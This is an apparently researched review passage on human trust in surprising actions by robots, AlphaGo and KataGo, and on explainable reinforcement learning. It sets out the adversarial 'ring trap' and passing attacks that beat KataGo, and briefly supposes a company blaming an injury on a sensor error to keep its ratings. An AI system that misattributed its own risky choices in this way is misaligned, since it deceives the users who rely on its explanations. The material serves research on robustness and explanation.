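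The viewers had nothing at stake, so they mostly had to imagine the vulnerability that trust requires. A person who has to follow the robot might react more strongly.

### The dry riverbed

In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 participants, mostly university students, played through a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. They had to reach a drop zone in time for a helicopter to drop supplies, and to count red and blue barrels that might contain bombs. The robot led the way, and the participants had to stay close to it.

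All participants first saw the route on a map and in a video. The experimenters told them to follow it strictly because the team had coordinated it with the helicopter pilot. In a training mission, the robot kept to the route and crossed a river by a bridge. In the real mission, it left the route before the river came into view. For half the participants, the robot gave regular spoken updates in both missions, and when it left the route it said it had found a faster one because the river had dried up. For the other half, the robot never spoke.

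The team then either crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early, or found quicksand, missed the helicopter and failed the mission. A loss of trust is easiest to call a mistake in the successful version, where an unexpected action had a good outcome.

Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a scale from 1 to 7 at four points in each mission. Ratings fell when the robot left the route silently but held steady when it explained the turn. At that point, the explaining robot was rated 1.2 points higher than the silent one (p < 0.001). The gap shrank to 1.0 before the outcome and 0.8 after it, but remained significant.

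The outcome had a larger effect. At the end, people whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed. Failure reduced trust in both robots about equally, although Kox and colleagues had expected it to reduce trust in the silent robot more, since that robot had already lost some. Success restored much of the trust the silent robot had lost. Its final ratings after a success did not differ significantly from those of a robot that had explained itself and failed. However, with only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest interaction between explanation and outcome.

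It was reasonable for participants to lose some trust in the silent robot. They had just heard that keeping to the route was crucial, and whether or not the shortcut worked, they now knew that the robot might abandon an agreed plan without warning. The effect of the outcome is harder to justify, because the robot made the same decision in both versions. People show outcome bias when they think better of a decision because it happened to turn out well. But the failed crossing also showed participants that the robot could misjudge a river.

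In the failed missions, the robot announced that the river had dried up when it had not fully done so. Until the team reached the quicksand, participants could not know this, and the false explanation kept their ratings as high as the true one did. An explanation that people cannot check may therefore preserve trust without making it better calibrated.

People may also have been responding to the voice, because one robot talked and the other did not. Kox and colleagues reply that the two robots received similar ratings in training, when one gave routine updates and the other was silent. This makes a general liking for talking robots unlikely. It does not rule out that any remark at the moment of the turn would have helped, because no robot announced the turn without giving a reason. Lyons and colleagues provide better evidence that the reason matters, because explanations that gave the reason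 worked best in their comparison.

Perceived ability and integrity followed the overall pattern, though ability changed more. The turn had no clear effect on perceived benevolence. People apparently saw the silent robot as less competent and less principled, but no less concerned for them.

### Apologies and justifications

Researchers had studied trust repair mainly after errors, often by having the robot apologise. A robot that has found a better route has made no error, and an apology could lead the user to think it has. Lyons and colleagues tested explanations partly for this reason.

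When a robot really has failed, explaining the cause can help, but the evidence suggests that this depends on how much damage the failure does. Correia, Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Fault Justification in Human-Robot Trust*, analysed data from 97 people who solved picture puzzles with a small humanoid robot. For most of them, the robot stuttered midway through the third puzzle and froze for 50 seconds. Afterwards it either blamed a failure in its speech module or did not mention the problem. The game then either continued from the same point or restarted from the beginning.

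The fault lowered average trust from 90.9 to 84.3. When the game continued, average trust was 88.9 among people who heard the justification and 82.6 among those who did not. The higher score was not significantly below that of a robot that had never failed. When people lost their progress, the justification made no significant difference (81.4 with it and 84.8 without it). Correia and colleagues suggest that a justification alone was not enough for a fault that erased people's progress. They cite social psychology research which found that more serious harm requires a more extensive apology.

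They removed the items "dependable" and "predictable" from their trust scale because people's answers to them did not fit with the rest. The scores therefore leave out predictability, the quality that an unexpected action most directly calls into question.

The scores also do not measure what people would do. Correia and colleagues review earlier studies, including one in which Salem and colleagues found that people rated a faulty robot as less trustworthy but were just as willing to carry out its odd requests, such as pouring orange juice. In another, Robinette and colleagues found that people tended to follow a robot in an emergency evacuation whether or not they had seen it make mistakes.

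### Errors and choices

A robot can also deliberately put a person in danger because it judges the risk worth taking. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared people's reactions to such a choice and to an error. Forty-four students played two virtual scouting missions, in which they had to search an area as thoroughly and quickly as possible while a partner with a bomb sensor walked ahead. The partner was a soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half, and an experimenter controlled it in both cases.

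The partner first guided the student safely past an explosive. Later, an explosion went off a few metres ahead, which was meant to startle the student but did no harm. In the mission with the error, the partner then said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. In the mission with the choice, it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations included the words "I know this exposed you to danger".

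The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

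After the error explanation, all three ratings rose significantly. Benevolence and integrity returned almost to their original levels, but ability recovered only partly. After the choice explanation, ability also recovered partly, integrity did not change significantly, and benevolence fell further. Students liked the partner less after the choice explanation than after the error explanation, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

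The results were similar for the soldier and the robot. Based on earlier studies, Kox and colleagues had expected people to forgive errors more readily in a human and risky choices more readily in a machine. Both partners were figures on a screen, which may have hidden a difference that would appear with a physical robot.

Surprisingly, admitting to a weak sensor raised the ratings of the partner's ability. Kox and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The words "I failed" may have worked as an apology, which the choice explanation did not contain. If so, part of the difference between the two explanations lies in their wording. Some students also seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

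The increase in trust after the error explanation was not clearly deserved. A sensor that is too weak to detect one explosive will probably miss the next one, so the students had learned of a permanent defect. The students who heard the choice explanation had learned something true about their partner's priorities, and could reasonably conclude that it gave less weight to their safety. That explanation did not repair trust, but it may have left students with a more accurate sense of how much to trust the robot.

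The sample was small, and soldiers, who train to put the mission first, might object less to the choice than the students did. The choice may also have seemed worse because the students learned only halfway through the mission that speed could come before their safety. Kox and colleagues suspect that some of them felt deceived.

### When the choice was made for reward

A surprising action by an RL agent is usually more like a choice than an error, because the agent picks it for its expected reward. That reward may already trade off the user's safety against something else.

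Suppose, with invented figures, that designers give a guide robot 10 points for arriving on time and subtract 50 if the person gets hurt. The quick route has a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 5 per cent chance of injury. The slow route has a 50 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 1 per cent chance of injury. Ignoring the discount factor, the expected rewards are:

quick route: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.0

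slow route: 0.50 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 4.5

The robot takes the quick route. If the designers had subtracted 200 for an injury, the values would be −0.5 for the quick route and 3.0 for the slow one, and the robot would take the slow one. If the person gets hurt on the quick route, the robot's sensors and calculations may all have worked correctly. The honest explanation would then be that the time saved was worth more than the added risk. A very similar explanation lowered benevolence ratings in the explosion experiment, so a company that cared only about its ratings would have a reason to call the injury a sensor error instead.

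Kox and colleagues point out that a robot has no intentions of its own and that its developers set its priorities. A user who stops believing the guide robot is benevolent has in effect learned how much weight its designers gave to an injury. For a trained agent, this is true only to the extent that the reward expresses what the designers wanted.

People accept some detours that a robot chooses to make. The robot at the dry riverbed also chose to save time and said so, and its ratings held steady until the outcome. That choice appeared to serve the participant's own goal, whereas in the explosion experiment the partner gained time by putting the participant at risk. Users are therefore likely to respond better to an RL agent that explains a harmless detour than to one that explains why it sacrificed their safety. *When Robots Say No* (2025) considers an intermediate case, in which a robot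 declines a user's command because it is urgently helping a bystander. The refusal may be legitimate, but a user who doesn't know about the bystander may doubt that the robot still shares the team's goals.

One remedy is to state the priorities before the mission. Kox and colleagues expect that people would then react less severely to a deliberate risk, though they have not tested this. In an earlier study, they found a similar effect when an agent reported its certainty, for example that it detected danger with 80 per cent certainty. People generally trusted the agent more and lost less trust after wrong advice.

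### Explaining before the surprise

Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), of the research institute SRI International, propose in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* that an agent should predict which of its actions will surprise people and explain them beforehand. The idea came from their work on autonomous agents. When an agent suddenly changed course, the researchers almost always assumed something had gone wrong, and then found that the agent had a good reason, such as a more urgent task. If even the developers made this mistake, users would probably make it more often.

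An agent seldom knows how likely a particular user thinks each action is, so Gervasio and colleagues list seven things that people commonly expect of a cooperative agent. The agent explains itself when it is about to violate one of these expectations. Most of the examples involve drones that fight fires and rescue people.

| What the user expects | When the agent should explain | Example |
|---|---|---|
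| It will act as it has before. | Its records show different actions in similar situations. | A drone abandons a rescue because its engine is on fire. |
| It will follow normal procedure. | The situation is rare. | A drone carrying civilians stops to put out a fire that is blocking another drone's exit. |
| It has the same information as the user. | Its decision depends on information the user lacks. | A map application suggests an odd route because of traffic. |
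| It will respect stated preferences. | It has to violate one. | A drone enters a no-fly zone to avoid dangerous winds. |
| It will take the obvious option. | A different option works equally well. | A drone puts out two fires in an unexpected order. |
| It will keep to its plan. | It makes a significant change of direction or target. | A drone diverts to a group of people it has just detected. |
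| It will move towards its goal. | It seems to be heading somewhere else. | A drone flies to a depot to collect equipment. |

The robot at the riverbed would have met at least two of these conditions, because it changed its plan and had information about the river that the participant could not see.

Gervasio and colleagues were also trying a different method with an RL agent in a simple grid world. They altered the agent's path slightly at various points to find where a small change of action would lead to a very different outcome. This identifies the decisions that matter most. These need not be the ones that surprise people, since an agent may act as expected at a critical moment and do something baffling when little depends on it.

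A more direct approach is to simulate how the user would plan the robot's route, as Reitter, Xu and colleagues do in *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators*. Their model assumes that people pick the straight line that brings the robot closest to its goal, repeat this from the end of that line, and backtrack if they get stuck. The robot can instead search for the shortest workable route. If its path differs from the one the model predicts, the system gives a spoken explanation, for instance that it has seen glass on the floor and planned a way round it. *Predicting Surprise Judgments from Explanation Graphs* describes a model that predicts how surprising people will find an event, but that model needs explanations people have already supplied, and a robot in a new situation would not have them.

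There is little direct evidence that predicting surprise works. Gervasio and colleagues tested their idea on four people, who looked at snapshots of a drone mission with and without pop-up explanations. All four found the explanations useful, but this was an opinion about the pop-ups, not a measure of trust. Reitter and colleagues described a 40-participant experiment that they had not yet finished.

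There is better evidence for explaining early. The riverbed robot gave its reason as it turned, before anyone could see the consequences, and its ratings did not fall. Kox and colleagues also cite a study of automated driving in which explanations strengthened trust when they came before an event rather than after it. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) explained a robot's expected behaviour to its supervisors and measured how willing they were to get on with their own task while it worked. The explanation helped counteract the effect of seeing a new robot in an unfamiliar place, which is some evidence that explanations affect behaviour as well as ratings.

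### The burden of explanations

People delegate work so they can stop thinking about it, and a robot that explains everything could prevent this. In the riverbed experiment, people who heard the robot's updates did not report a significantly higher workload than the others, and they counted the barrels about as well. But the robot spoke only four times in each mission, and Kox and colleagues report that some other studies of such information found more workload, some less and some no change.

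The routine updates in the training mission had no measurable effect on trust, because the robot was doing what everyone expected. If a robot commented on every action, most of its remarks would therefore take up the user's attention and achieve little. Suppose a robot makes 200 decisions an hour, of which 10 would surprise its user, and each explanation takes 5 seconds. Explaining all 200 takes almost 17 minutes. If the robot explains only the 20 decisions it predicts will be surprising, and these include 8 of the 10 real surprises, the explanations take less than 2 minutes and the user is unprepared for two surprises. Gervasio and colleagues argue that well-chosen explanations can even reduce the burden on the user, who has fewer reasons to stop and question the agent.

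Reitter and colleagues designed their experiment to test this trade-off by comparing no explanations, explanations on request, constant explanations and explanations only when the model predicts surprise. They expected people to monitor the robot and perform a second task best in the last condition. They also planned to include a robot that makes mistakes, to see whether explanations lead people to trust it too much.

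Shortening a robot's explanation to save the user's time can remove the part that makes it useful. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023), online participants watched videos of robots on an inspection task and heard different kinds of explanation. Telling participants what the robot had done earlier increased their trust and helped keep their mental models accurate, but only if the explanation also described the circumstances. Some explanations that left out the circumstances made participants wrongly confident that they understood the robot.

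The participants in the riverbed and explosion experiments could not refuse to follow their partners, and an explanation is of limited use to someone who can't act on it. Gervasio and colleagues list the chance to intervene as one benefit of an early warning, since a supervisor who learns that a drone is about to divert can send another one instead. Kox and colleagues support an earlier proposal that a robot should ask permission before departing from a plan, or that people should decide beforehand when it may act alone. Answering a request for permission takes at least as much attention as reading an explanation, and a person who cannot see the river has little basis for an answer. Deciding beforehand takes attention only once, but it covers only the situations people anticipated.

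## AlphaGo's move 37 and trust in Go programs

Unlike in the robot experiments, the surprises in the board game Go came from an agent trained partly by RL, and some of the world's strongest players encountered them in public. Those players came to admire one of the agent's strangest moves, and professionals have since changed how they play.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search exhaustively, and before 2015 the best programs played only at the level of good amateurs.

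In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Lee had predicted that he would win by a landslide. AlphaGo won 4–1.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the edge and AlphaGo's was on the fifth. Pressing from that height gives the opponent a good deal of territory along the side in exchange for influence over the centre, and that influence may turn out to be worth nothing.

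Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier. According to a *Wired* report quoted by the blogger rfmcdonald, he found move 37 odd at first, then beautiful. "I've never seen a human play this move," he said. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, called it creative and unique. Lee took unusually long to respond to the move. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that he had considered AlphaGo "merely a machine", but that the move convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

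Google, which owned DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. For a spectator who shared this estimate, the surprise formula gives 13.3 bits, about three times the surprise of a 1-in-20 action.

AlphaGo won the game 174 moves later, but that is weak evidence that move 37 was good. The professional An Younggil called Lee's answer "exquisite" and thought control of the game changed hands several times afterwards. If AlphaGo had lost, some people who praised the move might have remembered it as a blunder, much as people judged the robot at the riverbed partly by whether its shortcut worked. Even after move 37, some players doubted the program's strength until it withstood a severe attack in the third game.

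### How AlphaGo chose the move

DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million moves from 160,000 online games. It then used RL to improve the network by having it play against other versions of itself. A second network, the value network, learned from self-play games to predict the winner from any position. During a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones.

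In simplified form, the search gives each possible move a score and explores the move with the highest one:

score = value + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

The value is the average result of the continuations explored so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Here, p is the probability that a strong human would play the move, N is the number of simulations run from the position, n is the number that began with this move, and c is a constant. The program therefore explores a move early if a strong human would be likely to play it, but the move's bonus shrinks as more simulations begin with it.

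Suppose, using invented figures, that c is 5, every move starts with a value of 0, a familiar move has a p of 0.3 and an odd move has a p of 0.0001. After 100 simulations, 50 of them on the familiar move, the familiar move scores 0.29 and the odd one 0.005, so the search does not explore the odd move. After 10,000 simulations, 5,000 of them on the familiar move, the scores are 0.03 and 0.05, and the search explores the odd move. If its continuations go well and its value rises to 0.10, it will stay ahead even after its bonus has vanished. AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most, so with enough further simulations it will play the odd one.

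In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, katbailey argues that move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome the low probability that a human would play it. katbailey infers this from how the search works, since Google's account of the match gives the probability but not the value. On this explanation, AlphaGo chose the move because the evaluations it learned in self-play outweighed the low probability it learned from human games.

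AlphaGo's reward explains another kind of surprising move, one that appears to lose points. The program maximises its probability of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. Move 167 of the same game looked to commentators like a blatant mistake that gave Lee a chance. An Younggil suggested that such slack moves might be better understood as a declaration of victory. The program may have given up points it didn't need, which a spectator counting territory would see as a loss.

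### Game four

Lee's most famous move was move 78 of the fourth game, a wedge in the centre of the board. Google estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000 as well. Gu Li, another leading professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it.

AlphaGo answered badly. At move 79 it estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. The estimate fell sharply at move 87, and the program then played a series of very poor moves until move 101. It resigned at move 180. The poor moves were as unexpected as move 37, but they gave spectators a good reason to trust the program less in positions of this kind.

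The commentator David Ormerod suspected a known weakness of tree search. The search saves time by neglecting continuations that look irrelevant, but one of them may prove decisive. In the formula above, an opponent's move with a p of 0.0001 receives few simulations, so the program hardly examines the replies to it. A low probability like the one AlphaGo's search overcame to find move 37 could thus have left it unprepared for move 78.

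In June 2016, Aja Huang of DeepMind reported that the team had corrected the fault and that AlphaGo would now answer move 78 accurately and keep its lead. If so, the "divine" move worked because AlphaGo responded badly to it, and people can overrate a surprising human move for the same reason as a surprising machine move.

### How professionals changed their play

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, to judge the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo chose the alternative it preferred and estimated the chance of winning after both moves. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55 per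 cent chance of winning and the professional's gives 52 per cent, the professional's move scores 97.

They measured a game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. A game scores 50 if its first new sequence appears at move 10, and 40 if it appears at move 20. Scores tend to fall over the years because the database keeps growing, so it takes more moves to reach a new sequence.

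Decision quality changed comparatively little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Novelty jumped at about the same time. Shin and colleagues also compared novel moves with all others, allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. Before superhuman programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than the others on average. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which almost closed the gap.

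Professionals copied the programs. *PGD* (2022), a study of a large database of professional games, found that agreement with the AI's preferred moves rose steeply after 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) reports the same pattern. But copying does not fully explain the improvement in their play. When Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still improved. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has left known sequences, and in replies to opponents who had departed from the program's line. Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, to the database hardly changed the rise in novelty.

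These results fit the idea that players learned something general from the programs, but the study cannot establish that AI raised novelty and that novelty then raised quality. Using KataGo to judge the moves may also bias the results slightly. It belongs to the same family of programs that professionals study with, so it may rate errors they learned from those programs as good moves.

Later work makes the break in 2016 look less abrupt. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension, the extent to which the fates of different groups and contested areas depend on one another. They placed a stone at random, observed how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed, and repeated this many times. Areas whose forecasts shifted together counted as linked, and tension is high when there are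 many strong links. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. The rise began when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo cannot have caused all of it.

The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes the disruption from superhuman AI as modest and short-lived compared with four centuries of recorded Go games. The variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining before AlphaGo.

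All of this is evidence that players rely on Go programs, but none of these studies asked players how far they trusted them. A professional may play a program's opening because rivals have prepared it and not knowing it would be a disadvantage, or may copy a move without believing in the reasoning behind it. Lee's remarks show how a player's attitude to AI can differ from their use of it. After the match he said AlphaGo had made him realise that he must study Go more. When he retired in 2019, he explained that he could never be the top player because AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated". His great confidence in the machine's ability contributed to his leaving the game.

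### The attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed that a superhuman Go program could lose to a weak player. They tested KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

The new agent, called the adversary, was trained by RL against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of through the usual self-play, and it learned only from its own moves. It could feed positions to KataGo's network and see its outputs, but it had no access to the network's internal parameters. It was rewarded for beating this copy of KataGo and did not need to play Go well.

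A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary against the repaired program.

The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo was set to play well above human strength. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. But the adversary lost to human amateurs, who avoided the trap. For most of a typical game that it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often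 collapsed only one move before the capture.

People could learn the method too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent.

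KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which a ring trap was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but with further training it learned a variation that worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they alternately trained attacker and defender for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer.

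| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None against ring traps | Ring trap | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | New ring trap | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | New ring trap | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Same | Repeated gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
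| Training on ring positions and the gift attack, to May 2024 | New ring trap | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring trap | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | New ring trap | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the defenders different amounts of search. The defences made attacks require more compute, and each protected well against the attacks it had been trained on, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

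Since the new type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An agent that practises only against itself faces an opponent that shares its blind spots and so never exploits its mistakes in judging a ring.

### What a record of wins can justify

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. A simple calculation shows how a long record can hide them:

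overall loss rate = (1 − s) × a + s × b

Here s is the share of games that contain a trap, a is the loss rate in ordinary games and b is the loss rate in games with a trap. Suppose a is 0.1 per cent, b is 97 per cent and a trap arises by chance in one game in 100,000. The overall loss rate is then about 0.101 per cent, a difference too small to detect in any realistic number of games. But an opponent who knows the trap can set it in every game, which makes s equal to 1 and raises the loss rate to 97 per cent.

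KataGo's record is good evidence about games like those in the record, but almost no evidence about positions that earlier opponents had no reason to create. A professional who asks KataGo about an ordinary opening is justified in trusting it highly, and the attacks give little reason to stop. Trust in KataGo therefore needs to be specific, in Lee and See's sense, and higher for ordinary openings than for the ring positions used in the attacks.

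Users cannot easily tell when a position is outside the range that a Go program plays reliably. KataGo's confidence is not a reliable warning sign, as the estimates above 99 per cent show, and neither is the user's own surprise. Move 37 looked strange to people, but self-play had evidently prepared AlphaGo well for what followed. KataGo can lose to a ring of stones that an amateur would handle easily. The risk depends on whether the position is unlike those in the program's training, and someone who has watched only its victories has little means of knowing that.

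### Why players accepted the surprises

Professional Go players adopted unfamiliar ways of playing from a learned agent, whereas most of the Hanabi players in the 2021 experiment preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one. Several differences between the games could explain this contrast, but none of the Go studies tested them.

One possible explanation for Go players' trust in AlphaGo is that they could check its results. The games were public, each ended in a clear win or loss, and anyone could replay them. In Hanabi the score was also visible, but it belonged to the team, so a good score did not show that the AI partner had played well. AlphaGo played alone, so its wins were evidence of its own ability. This would also explain why the third game did more than move 37 to remove players' doubts.

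People's reactions may also depend on the program's role. A Hanabi player has to act on a partner's strange hint at once, and both lose out if the guess is wrong. AlphaGo was an opponent, so its strange move did no harm to people who were only watching. Go programs later became tutors, whose advice professionals can test and reject before using it in a tournament. A Go player who had to partner AlphaGo, alternating moves without discussion, might have found move 37 as irritating as a baffling hint in Hanabi.

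Players also had time to reconsider move 37. Fan Hui changed his mind about it during the game, and others have had years to analyse it. In December 2017, DeepMind released a teaching tool with estimated winning chances for 6,000 openings, and other strong programs became available around the same time. A player could put an odd move on the board, try every reply that seemed to refute it and see how the program responded.

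The historical data cannot separate this last explanation from simple admiration for a winner. Shin and colleagues date the arrival of superhuman AI to a series of events in 2016 and 2017, including AlphaGo's victory and the appearance of other superhuman programs. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing players the same odd moves with and without the result of the game, and by letting only some players explore the alternatives before rating their trust.

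## Explaining an agent's choices to people without AI training

Professional Go players could study an odd move for years with the help of strong programs. Most people who use a trained agent have neither the skill nor the time for this. They also can't retrain the agent, and looking inside its neural network would tell them nothing. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning therefore try to compute explanations from the values and predictions the agent learned in training, instead of scripting them as the robot experimenters did.

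Researchers have proposed many methods for explaining an agent's choices but have tested few of them on people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 74 papers, only 16 of which included a user study.

### A game with fourteen decisions

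In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, though 78 per cent of participants had spent at least ten hours playing strategy games.

Commercial strategy games offer so many choices that each participant might have noticed different ones, so the researchers built a small game. At each decision, the agent must attack something in one of the map's four quadrants. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its friends. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

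All participants watched the same agent make the same 14 decisions. They first saw the map and predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. One group saw saliency maps, which highlighted the parts of the map that influenced the agent. Another saw reward bars, which showed what kinds of reward the agent expected from each possible attack. A third group saw both, and the control group saw neither. At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions for accuracy.

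### Dividing a Q-value by kind of reward

A Q-value is a single number, so it shows which action the agent prefers but not why. Reward decomposition divides the number into parts that a person can interpret. Suppose each reward r is the sum of a part e, for what happens to enemies, and a part f, for what happens to friends. The Q-value is then:

Q = expected value of [(e₁ + f₁) + γ(e₂ + f₂) + γ²(e₃ + f₃) + …]

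The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the terms can be regrouped:

Q = expected value of (e₁ + γe₂ + γ²e₃ + …) + expected value of (f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …)

The first bracket is a Q-value that counts only enemies, and the second is one that counts only friends. The same steps work for any number of reward types:

Q(state, action) = sum of Q_c(state, action) over all reward types c

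The agent in the experiment used a separate neural network for each of six reward types. It added up the six values for every possible attack and chose the attack with the highest total. The reward bars displayed these same values, so they showed the agent's preferences exactly.

An invented example shows how the bars can explain an apparently suicidal attack. The agent has little health left and can attack a large enemy fort or a small one. If it attacks the large fort, it does 30 points of damage and dies, which ends the game. If it attacks the small fort, it earns 20 points for the damage and 100 for destroying it, then moves to a new map, where it expects to find only friendly forts. Since the rules require an attack, it will have to destroy one, losing 20 points for the damage and 100 for the destruction. With γ at 0.9, these later penalties count as 18 and 90.

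| Reward type | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort | Advantage of the large fort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemy forts | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Destruction of enemy forts | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Damage to friendly forts | 0 | −18 | 18 |
| Destruction of friendly forts | 0 | −90 | 90 |
| **Total** | **30** | **12** | **18** |

Someone watching the game sees the agent pass up an easy target and attack a fort it cannot destroy. The bars explain this choice by showing that the agent predicts its survival would harm its friends more than it would gain from the small fort. The participant who gave the best description in the experiment similarly wrote that the real agent attacked the largest base so that it would take the most damage and spare its allies.

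With many reward types, a full set of bars can overwhelm the user. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues propose showing only the reasons that decide the agent's choice. Their method adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, which total 100 in the example. It then adds up the advantages, largest first, until they outweigh the disadvantages. The two bars for friendly forts total 108, so the display can omit the 10 points for damage to enemy forts. It also keeps the most important disadvantage, the 100 points for destroying the small fort, because without it the user couldn't see why both advantages were needed.

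### Bars that expose a mistake

Reward bars can also show that an agent has a bad reason for its choice. The agent in the experiment predicted heavy penalties for harming friends, often even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues traced this flaw, which they call "paranoia", to the training method. An agent in training sometimes acts at random to find new strategies, and this one sometimes attacked friendly forts by chance. Its learning rule, SARSA, estimates the value of continuing to behave this way, including the random attacks. The random attacks stopped when training ended, but the penalties remained in the agent's estimates.

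In the example above, suppose the next map will in fact contain an enemy fort. The trained agent would attack that fort and leave the friendly forts alone, so both penalties for friendly forts should be zero. Attacking the small fort would then be worth at least 120 points instead of 12, and the suicidal attack would be a mistake. A user could not discover this from the totals alone, but could see from the bars that the agent predicted large penalties for friendly forts, and ask why.

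Bars are only useful in this way if all the parts of the Q-value assume the same future actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined an earlier method that breaks this condition by training each part separately, as if the agent would always do what was best for that one reward type. In a simulated moon landing, an agent trained this way kept crashing. The bars showed that it left its engine off to avoid penalties for fuel, speed and instability, which would all stop once it crashed. In a simpler game, the method gave the agent credit for gold it never collected. They prove that a different learning rule, which updates every part assuming the agent takes the best action overall, arrives at the correct values when the problem is small enough to store in a table.

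### Saliency maps by perturbation

A saliency map is made by changing part of the agent's input and measuring how much its output changes. Anderson and colleagues did this for each reward type:

saliency = size of the difference between Q_c(state, action) and Q_c(altered state, action)

The researchers altered whole objects instead of individual pixels. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, made a big fort small, turned a city into a fort, or changed an object's health by 30 per cent. Suppose lowering the large fort's health reduces the bar for damage to enemy forts from 30 to 21, while lowering the small fort's health reduces it only to 29. The differences are 9 and 1, so the large fort appears much brighter on the health map.

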